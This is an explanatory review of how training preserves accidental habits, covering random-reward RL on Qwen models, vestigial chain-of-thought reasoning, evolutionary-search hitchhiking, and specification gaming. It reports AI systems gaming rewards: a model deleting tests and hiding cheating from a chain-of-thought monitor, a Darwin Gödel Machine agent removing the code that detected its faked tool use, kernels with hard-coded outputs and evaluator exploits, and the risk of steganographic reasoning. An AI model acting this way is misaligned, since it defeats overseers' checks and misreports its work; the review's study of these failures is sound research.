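Shao and colleagues blame a safety feature of GRPO called clipping. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping discourages it from moving too far on the strength of that batch. For each token, let $r$ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage. Training tries to increase

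$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value of $r$ outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Once a token's ratio $r$ rises above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, because the expression stops increasing with $r$, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. Random rewards produce both kinds of advantage equally often, so the net push above 1.2 is downward. Below 0.8, the reverse happens and the net push is upward. Between the limits, the pushes cancel on average.

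For a token with a probability of 0.5, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Training can push the probability past either limit, and clipping then nudges it back. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the range runs from 0.68 to 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this one never reaches the upper limit, and clipping can only nudge it upwards. The same is true of any token that starts above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83.

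Clipping can therefore make likely tokens more likely even when the reward doesn't favor them. Code reasoning is a style that spans many tokens, but once a model has begun a line of Python, it probably assigns a probability near 1 to many of the tokens that follow. As evidence for this explanation, the slides report that training without clipping gave more erratic results and little or no improvement on average.

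Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model several times with settings that followed those of Shao and colleagues. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards. Chance updates partly cancel, as they did for the verbal tic, so a consistent bias one-seventeenth as large would match their typical total after about $17^2$, or 289, independent updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

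Chen and colleagues found that clipping affects how varied the model's answers are. Under random rewards, entropy, a measure of this variety, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The model could improve in both cases, so a loss of variety does not explain the gains either.

### Problems the model had already seen

A different explanation is that Qwen had seen many of the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.60% of the time, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%.

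In one example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench was too recent to be in Qwen's training data, and on it Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama both completed 0.0% of the problems when given the same share of each problem's text.

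Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, which no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen on expressions with five or ten steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily raised its performance, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains at most, while rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems.

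This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about MATH-500, because the two sets of problems differ in more than age. The generated problems have answers with many decimal places, and writing a program without running it would not help much with those.

Wu and colleagues also use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorised solutions. The tokens of a memorised solution are already very likely, so clipping can only raise their probability. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, and clipping does not consistently raise or lower it. Memorisation and clipping are therefore compatible explanations. Researchers disagree about whether the existing behaviour that random rewards strengthen is a useful style of reasoning or the recall of particular answers.

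In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for signs of recall. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen became more confident about the tokens of its answers while its modelling of the questions became less coherent. They traced this to a group of middle layers that trigger retrieval of a memorised solution and later layers that adapt to it.

Part of the gain may come from adapting to the chat template rather than from recall or reasoning. Developers usually wrap a question in this template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much worse with the template than without it because they had never been trained on it. Much of the apparent improvement was adaptation to the template. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, notes a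 criticism that the starting score should have been about 64.3%, not 49.4%. On that basis, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points instead of 21.4.

A meaningless prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that a prompt of "lorem ipsum"-style filler text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

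### Whether stronger models benefit

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. With random rewards, they trained a version of Llama that had learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model. It improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates grew so large that performance collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it too may have seen the test problems.

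These results show that prior exposure to the test is not enough, but it may still be necessary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and the teacher model for this version show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

Their theory has a gap as well. Take a group of $G$ answers, of which $n_c$ are correct. An accurate checker would give the correct answers a certain amount of reinforcement in total, and random rewards give them a different amount. Chen and colleagues call the difference the damage and show that on average it equals

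$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The damage also varies less from group to group, which fits the observation that stronger models train more smoothly. But the average damage equals all the reinforcement that an accurate checker would have given correct answers, so random rewards give them none on average, however strong the model is. A model's strength can therefore explain why it avoids harm, but not why it improves.

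### Where the dispute stands

The most recent experiments suggest that a model's score before training poorly predicts how random rewards will affect it. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when developers had started adding more carefully chosen data. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times for each of two sets of answers.

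The problems were synthetic, so the models could not have memorised them. On one set of answers, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. On the other set, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The later version started at only 13.5% accuracy, so it is hard to call it strong.

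In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, some random-reward runs raised a model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction prompts the model to reason and to put its answer in a particular format, though it contains no mathematics. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect of spurious rewards depends on the prompts used in training.

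Mao and colleagues think that random training can bring out an ability that a model has but does not reliably use. They concede that the change could be superficial, such as a better way of choosing tokens. The results also vary widely. Four of eight runs from the later OLMo-2 version ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. Across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. This looks more like accidental reinforcement, in which chance sometimes strengthens a useful behaviour and sometimes a harmful one, than like a steady bias.

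Gupta and Joshi, who searched for studies published up to September 2026, call the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. All three explanations, however, depend on what the model could already do. The evidence for memorisation is strong on MATH-500, and the template probably accounts for some of the gain there, but neither explains the improvement on synthetic problems. It is also unclear why Chen and colleagues saw gains without clipping when Shao and colleagues saw almost none.

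The dispute matters for other research because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model. If random rewards can raise a score by 20 points, a similar rise from a new training method is weak evidence that the method works. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test several model families and include a random reward for comparison.

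### Reasoning that no longer does any work

Code reasoning at least tends to accompany correct answers, but training can also preserve useless text. Before answering, many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that may run to thousands of words. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes parts of it as vestigial, like organs that have lost their function. These parts accompanied high reward during training but do not help the model reach its answer.

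The essay's main example is a model that decides on loan applications. The reward follows a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants and rejecting American ones. Early in training, the model sometimes approves a Canadian for an unrelated reason, perhaps after writing a paragraph about the applicant's savings. The decision earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat both the decision and the paragraph.

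Over many such rewards, the model learns the rule. It may state the applicant's nationality in its reasoning, or detect it internally and make the right decision without writing it down. Both methods earn the same reward. Once the model can reliably use the internal method, training does not favour written reasoning that mentions the rule or push the model to drop the paragraph about savings.

Andy Arditi, who had built the loan experiment with colleagues, tested whether the trained model still needed its reasoning. The model's decisions normally matched the rewarded rule 99.5% of the time. When he forced it to begin its response with the recommendation, its decisions still matched the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions, which asked for reasoning first, and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

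The essay concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. The gap of almost eight points between the two sets of instructions suggests that format matters, but the drop is large. If a model that ignored the rule would match it half the time by chance, a score of 81.3% would mean that the model applied the rule in about 63% of cases and chose at random in the rest, and a score of 73.6% would mean that it applied the rule in about 47%. The experiment shows that the model had learned much of the rule, but not how much the reasoning still contributed to its decisions.

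The model's written reasoning also depended on the correlations it started with. Arditi and colleagues tried many hidden rules, including "approve if net income is above zero" and its reverse. Before training, a model that mentions income usually goes on to favour applicants with more of it, so mentioning income is correlated with reward under the first rule and with failure under the reverse. They report that training tended to make a model mention the relevant attribute more often if using it had initially gone with correct decisions, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. Under the reversed rule, a model can therefore learn to reject applicants with positive incomes while writing about their degrees instead.

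The essay explains two other findings in the same way. Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions whose prompts leaked the expected answer, and the models often used the leak while giving false reasons for their answers. Reinforcement learning made them report using the leak slightly more often, but the improvement soon stopped, perhaps because they no longer needed to write about the leak to use it.

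OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on by deleting the tests. When its reasoning was not penalised, the model briefly stated this plan and carried it out. When a monitor penalised any mention of cheating, the model wrote long, apparently sincere attempts at the problem and then cheated. The essay suggests that these attempts are left over from an earlier stage of training, when the model tried to solve the problem before giving up. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, and the attempts might also have helped satisfy the monitor. Examining the model's reasoning at several points in training would help decide between these explanations.

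### Testing whether the reasoning matters

The causal importance of a passage of reasoning is how much the model's answer would change if the passage were changed or removed. Readers cannot measure this from the text alone, because a passage may have influenced the answer a great deal or not at all, regardless of how sensible it looks.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) gives a reason not to dismiss text just because it looks useless. Some reasoning models write passages that people cannot follow, which could plausibly be vestigial reasoning. But when the models had to answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so at least some of the illegible passages seem to have contributed to the answers.

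The same study sampled repeated attempts at the same questions and found no link between how legible an attempt was and whether it succeeded. Less legible attempts should have succeeded more often if illegible writing were an especially effective way to reason, and less often if it were merely noise that got in the way.

These two findings are compatible. In one attempt, a model may store an intermediate result in a garbled passage, so that deleting the passage loses the result. In another, it may state the same result clearly and do equally well. The deletion test also has the same weakness as Arditi's test. Reasoning with pieces missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model may do badly on it even if the missing pieces contained nothing useful. A fairer test would replace a passage with other text the model might plausibly have written and check whether the answer changed.

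The loan decisions are also much easier than most questions that need long reasoning. A model can learn to detect a nationality in a single internal step, but it probably cannot learn to do a ten-step calculation that way. Vestigial reasoning should therefore be most common on tasks that have become easy for the model.

### What a length penalty would remove

An obvious remedy is to subtract a small amount of reward for each token of reasoning. One commenter on the essay guessed that an aggressive penalty would eliminate most vestigial reasoning if the reward otherwise depended only on results and the model faced the kind of question it had trained on. The essay's author agreed that it probably would, but neither had tested it.

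Such a penalty can remove useful text as well as useless text, because it discourages any text that adds less reward than the penalty subtracts. Suppose the loan model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and gets a reward of 1 for each decision that matches the rule, which happens 99.5% of the time with the reasoning and 81.3% without it. The reasoning then adds 0.182 to the average reward. A penalty of 0.0005 per token subtracts 0.1, so the model still does better with the reasoning. A penalty of 0.001 subtracts 0.2, so the model would do better without it, although its error rate would rise from 0.5% to 18.7%. With further training, the model might learn to recover the lost accuracy without the reasoning.

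GRPO can amplify a small length penalty. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. If one answer were five tokens shorter than seven others of equal length, it would get an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get in a group of eight. On easy problems, where all the answers are correct, the penalty would determine the whole update.

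The main objection to a length penalty is that it could make the reasoning less useful to people who read it to check on a model. The essay advises against a penalty because it would encourage the model to fit more reasoning into fewer tokens through steganography, the hiding of information in text that appears to be about something else. Its author suggests that paraphrasing each sentence during training might prevent this, since a hidden code would be unlikely to survive. Nobody in the discussion had measured how much steganography a length penalty produces, or whether paraphrasing stops it.

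Some of the useless text may be worth keeping. A strong enough penalty would probably stop the loan model from writing any reasoning, leaving an inspector with nothing to read. The essay compares vestigial reasoning to fossils, which are useful to biologists even though they don't accurately show what living animals look like. A paragraph about an applicant's savings may no longer affect the decision, but it could still show what kind of reasoning coincided with reward earlier in training.

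## Accidents and loopholes in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search also preserves useless features. Each candidate has a genome, a string of values that encodes its behavior. A useless feature can spread because it is in the same genome as a useful one, an effect called hitchhiking.

### Hitchhiking in bit strings

Take four genomes of eight bits each, and a fitness score that gives 4 points for each half made up entirely of 1s.

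| Genome | Score |
|---|---|
| 1111 0010 | 4 |
| 0110 1101 | 0 |
| 1011 1011 | 0 |
| 0101 1110 | 0 |

If genomes leave offspring in proportion to their scores, the next generation is four copies of the first genome. The share of genomes with a 0 in the fifth position rises from 25% to 100%. Under the Price equation, this increase is due entirely to selection, although the 0 added nothing to the score. The 0 is in fact harmful, because the survivor needs three more 1s to complete its right half, while each of the three lost genomes needed only one.

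Recombination, which builds an offspring from parts of two parents, could have prevented this. The left half of the first genome and the right half of the last make 1111 1110, which is one bit short of a perfect score. But this only works while both genomes still exist. After the takeover all parents are identical, so recombining them changes nothing.

*The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, by Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, introduced a family of test problems on which recombination ought to excel. The simplest uses strings of 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. Each block of all 1s earns 8 points, and an incomplete block earns nothing. The researchers expected a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary algorithm that relies on recombination, to find complete blocks in different strings and combine them. They expected hill climbing, which alters one string at a time, to do badly.

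In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest reported that a genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 fitness evaluations over 200 runs to find the perfect string. A simple hill climber, which flipped one random bit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell, needed only 6,179. They attributed at least part of the difference to hitchhiking. Once a string completed a block, its copies spread quickly, along with any 0s in the rest of the string, so the population lost 1s it needed there.

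The 0s closest to a completed block were the hardest to lose. The algorithm recombined two strings by cutting both at the same point, chosen at random from 63, and swapping the ends. A cut had a 1 in 63 chance of separating a block from the bit right beside it, but a 40 in 63 chance of separating it from a bit 40 positions away.

Mitchell and colleagues also worked out what a genetic algorithm could achieve without these losses. Their idealised version knows the target blocks in advance, draws a fresh random string each time and saves every block it finds. With $N$ blocks of $K$ bits, it needs about

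$$2^K\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

evaluations, or roughly 700 for this problem. No real algorithm has that advance knowledge, so the figure is only a lower limit.

### Neutral drift

A feature can also take over a population without any useful neighbour. Suppose that all $N$ genomes in a population are equally fit, and that each new generation consists of $N$ copies of randomly chosen parents. By chance, some genomes leave no copies. Family lines keep dying out until every living genome descends from a single member of the original population. Since nobody has an advantage, each original member has the same $1/N$ chance of being that ancestor. A variant that $k$ members carry therefore takes over with probability

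$$\frac{k}{N}$$

which is its starting share. The linear reward-inaction rule gives the same result for two equally rewarded actions.

A variant in 30 of 100 genomes thus has a 30% chance of taking over, and a new mutation in one genome has a 1% chance. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation's chance is only 0.01%, but a larger population also produces more mutations. If each genome acquires a neutral mutation with probability $\mu$ per generation, a population of $N$ genomes produces $N\mu$ of them per generation, and a fraction $1/N$ eventually take over. Neutral mutations therefore take over at a rate of $\mu$ per generation, whatever the population size.

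A larger population drifts more slowly. Without new mutations, the chance that two randomly drawn genomes differ at a given position shrinks by a fraction $1/N$ per generation, on average, in a population of $N$. If an engineer stops the search after 300 generations, a population of 100 will have kept about 5% of its original variety, and a population of 10,000 will have kept 97%.

Drift can help a search as well. The Royal Road problems have plateaus, large sets of strings with the same score, and *Convergence of a Recombination-Based Elitist Evolutionary Algorithm* (2011) notes that candidates on a plateau should wander at random. The successful hill climber wandered because it accepted changes that left the score the same. Two stricter hill climbers accepted only improvements, and neither found the perfect string within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*,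 attribute the difference to this exploration of plateaus.

### Limits on hitchhiking

To limit hitchhiking, Mitchell and colleagues recommend a large population, slow selection and enough mutation to stop any position from settling on one value throughout the population. But selection that is too slow loses good blocks, and higher mutation rates break more of them. An eight-bit block survives copying intact 96% of the time if each bit flips with probability 0.005, but only 66% of the time if the probability is 0.05.

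In one modified problem, the researchers put 24 bits with no effect on fitness between neighbouring blocks, so that a cut was more likely to fall there. They also used a population of 2,000 and reduced the fitness differences. Hitchhiking fell significantly, and the population kept examples of every basic block throughout each run. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

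They then tried a 128-bit problem without the spacer bits, in which fitness rose in four levels as blocks combined. The genetic algorithm reached the third level about twice as often as the hill climber, though neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Hitchhiking therefore depends on the settings as well as the method.

### Towers, empty lists and organisms that stop copying

A faulty fitness function pushes every run in the same direction, unlike hitchhiking and drift. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, many of them caused by such faults.

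Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, to evolve ways of moving over land. His fitness function was a creature's average ground speed over its life of ten simulated seconds. The population evolved tall, rigid bodies that converted their height into speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

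Peter Krcah, who bred creatures to jump, found that fixing one fault could introduce another. He first measured the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures became tall towers that scored well without moving. He then measured how high the block that started closest to the ground rose. Some of the new scores were almost ten times higher, but the creatures that earned them still did not jump. They had a heavy "head" on a long pole and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole up into the air.

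GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each program by the number of tests it passed. For a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with target files, and one candidate deleted the files. Every candidate then received a perfect score, so selection had no differences to act on. The researchers had to change the fitness functions or forbid certain behaviours.

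Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, become robust to mutation. It took him three attempts to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He first tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but an organism that performed the tasks that sped up copying only half of the time still had an even chance of passing. Finally, he tracked copying rates along each family line and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

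Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for how surprising the stories were, so the collection cannot show how often such faults occur. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers measured and what they wanted.

### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, on a chip whose internal connections software can change. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly. But Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, performance dropped, apparently because the circuit was using a subtle electromagnetic interaction with them.

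Those components looked like hitchhikers until Thompson switched them off and found that they affected the circuit. A feature that appears useless in a genome may still have a function, and so may an odd passage in a chain of thought.

The circuit really did distinguish the signals, so it was not a loophole like Sims's towers, and Lehman and colleagues list it among valid solutions rather than exploited bugs. It is closer to the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, because the chip and the temperature range stayed the same throughout training and nothing penalised a design that depended on them. If Thompson had wanted a circuit that he could copy onto other chips, one could still call the fitness function faulty for leaving out that requirement. Either way, the natural fix is to score each candidate on several chips at several temperatures.

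Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune used a similar fix in an experiment meant to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They always alternated food and poison, so the evolved networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had earned the last reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

### Program search with language models

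In newer systems, a language model writes the mutations. The model is prompted with a high-scoring program and instructed to write a better one. An evaluator then runs the new program, which becomes a parent for later attempts if it scores well. A language model can rewrite several lines of code consistently in one step, which a random mutation can rarely do.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia chips. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, but outside researchers could not reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In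 some cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the check for correct output.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the released kernels. The median speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82 times, which is slower than the original code, and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The earlier figures came from closed-source scripts, so the comparison is not exact. When the researchers fixed the flaw and ran the search themselves, they got a median speedup of 1.10 times, so the method worked, but its gains were far smaller than Sakana had claimed.

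*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a follow-up to Sakana's project, introduced a stricter evaluator. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that the follow-up found kernels with false speedups of 50 to 120 times that passed the checks of KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks. Some of these kernels contained hard-coded correct outputs for particular inputs.

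Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine* a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent combines a fixed language model with program code, which the agent edits to produce its offspring. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The software recorded special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the evaluator counted this as imitated tool use and lowered the score.

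After 150 rounds, one agent had a perfect score of 2.0, which its family line had reached in only two modifications. Despite instructions to leave the markers unchanged, it had removed the code that recorded them. The evaluator then found no imitations, although the false claims continued. Another agent scored 1.67 by honest means, for instance by deleting invented tool use from the output. Selection by score alone would have favoured the agent that removed the recording code. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents. They found that such exploits were more frequent when the agents could see these functions.

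*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes similar gaps. It used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator did not check whether a rule stayed within the memory limit, and the search found a program that exploited this. In a later run, the winning program had altered code that was meant to stay unchanged. OpenEvolve did not enforce this restriction, and its default prompt did not mention it. The researchers discarded that program, from round 1,264, and reported an earlier one from round 1,073. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from a single run whether the discovery is reliable or the result of a lucky lineage.

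*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls reward hacking a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. One user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. A second AI system reviewed each experiment's setup for known weaknesses before the search began. This helped, but exploits were still common.

Restricting what the model may edit also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make limited edits. In one example, a program meant to balance work among a model's parts, called experts, achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of them zero weight.

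A missed exploit does more harm when a search breeds new programs from a population of earlier ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and fill the population with variants of the same trick. In its system, Vesper, a separate agent inspects every program that passes evaluation, and any suspected exploit is barred from becoming a parent.

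*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that gains on the visible tests failed to carry over to hidden ones in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures cover iterative code improvement in general and may include ordinary overfitting to the visible tests as well as exploits like those above.

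### Evolution compared with reinforcement learning

The evidence does not show that evolutionary methods are generally more or less prone to these habits than gradient-based reinforcement learning. Researchers have used both on KernelBench, and both exploited it. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model by reinforcement learning, found that a kernel could reuse the correct answer left in memory by the reference program, and fixed this by running the new kernel first. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), reinforcement learning produced kernels that distorted the timer by opening extra processing streams, which gave an entirely false 18-fold speedup.

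Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 32 simulations of real regulations, removed the amendments that had historically closed loopholes, and rewarded a language model for good outcomes under the old rules. With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes and an evolutionary search 53.44%. Repeated sampling, which involves no learning, found 53.75%. The evolutionary method recombined and rewrote text without changing the model's parameters, so the comparison is as much between learning and not learning as between gradients and evolution.

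Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) also favour evolution in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, where they report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. They trained models with billions of parameters using evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to the parameters, scores the altered copies and moves towards the changes that scored best. But this method can still exploit loopholes. When researchers at the University of Freiburg used a simple version to play the Atari game Q\*bert, it found an unknown bug that kept awarding points after the first level. According to Lehman and colleagues, this raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

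None of these comparisons measures accidental habits. In principle, a population can keep alternatives that a single policy would lose, but only if selection is slow enough. In the first Royal Road experiment, the genetic algorithm lost so many alternatives to hitchhiking that a hill climber working on a single string was ten times faster.

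## Proxy rewards that part from the intended goal

A learner that starts with no skill may never reach a distant goal by luck, so designers often add small rewards along the way. They call this shaping, a term from behavioural psychology. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a target. At one stage they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the target but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

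The notes *Reward shaping* (2021) explain that circling was the better policy under this reward. Suppose the agent starts 100 metres from the target, earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the target earns 100 points in total. Riding in a circle 10 metres across brings the agent about 10 metres closer during half of each lap and takes it about 10 metres away during the other half, so each lap earns about 10 points. After 11 laps, the agent has earned more than it would by arriving.

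### Why the proxy works at first

The reward for approach wasn't useless, because an agent that keeps falling over has to learn to ride before it can do anything else. Suppose each attempt ends in a fall, which earns 0, a ride to the target, which earns 1, or a long spell of circling, which earns 2. A beginner falls in 90% of attempts, reaches the target in 9.9% and circles in 0.1%. With the exponential update and a learning rate of 0.1, the shares change like this:

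| Updates | Falls | Reaches target | Circles | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.50 |
| 34 | 19% | 62% | 19% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 1.56 |
| 80 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 1.97 |

The reward function stays the same throughout training. An outcome becomes more common as long as it earns more than the average reward, and reaching the target always earns 1. The average starts at only 0.1 because most attempts end in falls. By update 34, circling has raised it to 1, and from then on training makes arrivals rarer. Under the covariance rule, this means the covariance between reward and arrival changes from positive to negative. The average reward keeps rising steadily, so someone tracking only that number would not notice the decline in arrivals.

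### Shaping without loops

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the target. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

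where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$ and the added reward is just the change in potential. If the bicycle goes from A to B to C and back to A, it collects

$$[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C) - \Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A) - \Phi(C)] = 0$$

so a loop earns nothing. The agent pays for each metre of retreat exactly what it earned for the approach.

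With discounting, the intermediate potentials still cancel, and a ride of $T$ steps from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ earns a total shaping reward of $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the ride goes on forever, the first term approaches zero. If it ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent starts 100 metres from the target. An agent that stays at that distance forever collects 1 point per step, which totals 100 points after discounting. An agent that rides to the target also collects 100 points from shaping, plus the original reward for arriving.

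Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make an inferior policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several common algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of future reward already include the potentials.

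The guarantee preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, so it doesn't correct a reward that is wrong. It also applies only to that best policy, which a learner may never find.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect racing ability. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, each time just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

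DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This helps show the connection with the bicycle, but making the shaping reward potential-based would not have fixed the game by itself. According to OpenAI, the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so shaping had no sound original reward to preserve, and the designers would have had to add one.

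OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race, or having people evaluate some of its attempts. It also proposed inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that if those games give only a small penalty for driving off the road, the agent might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where it is serious.

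### Hackable rewards and more capable agents

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave a formal definition of this problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ the average under the intended reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

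$$J_1(\pi') > J_1(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') < J_2(\pi)$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers performance on the intended goal. For a cyclist who can only fall or ride to the target, a reward for approaching the target is not hackable, because it ranks riding to the target above falling. It becomes hackable once the cyclist can also ride in circles.

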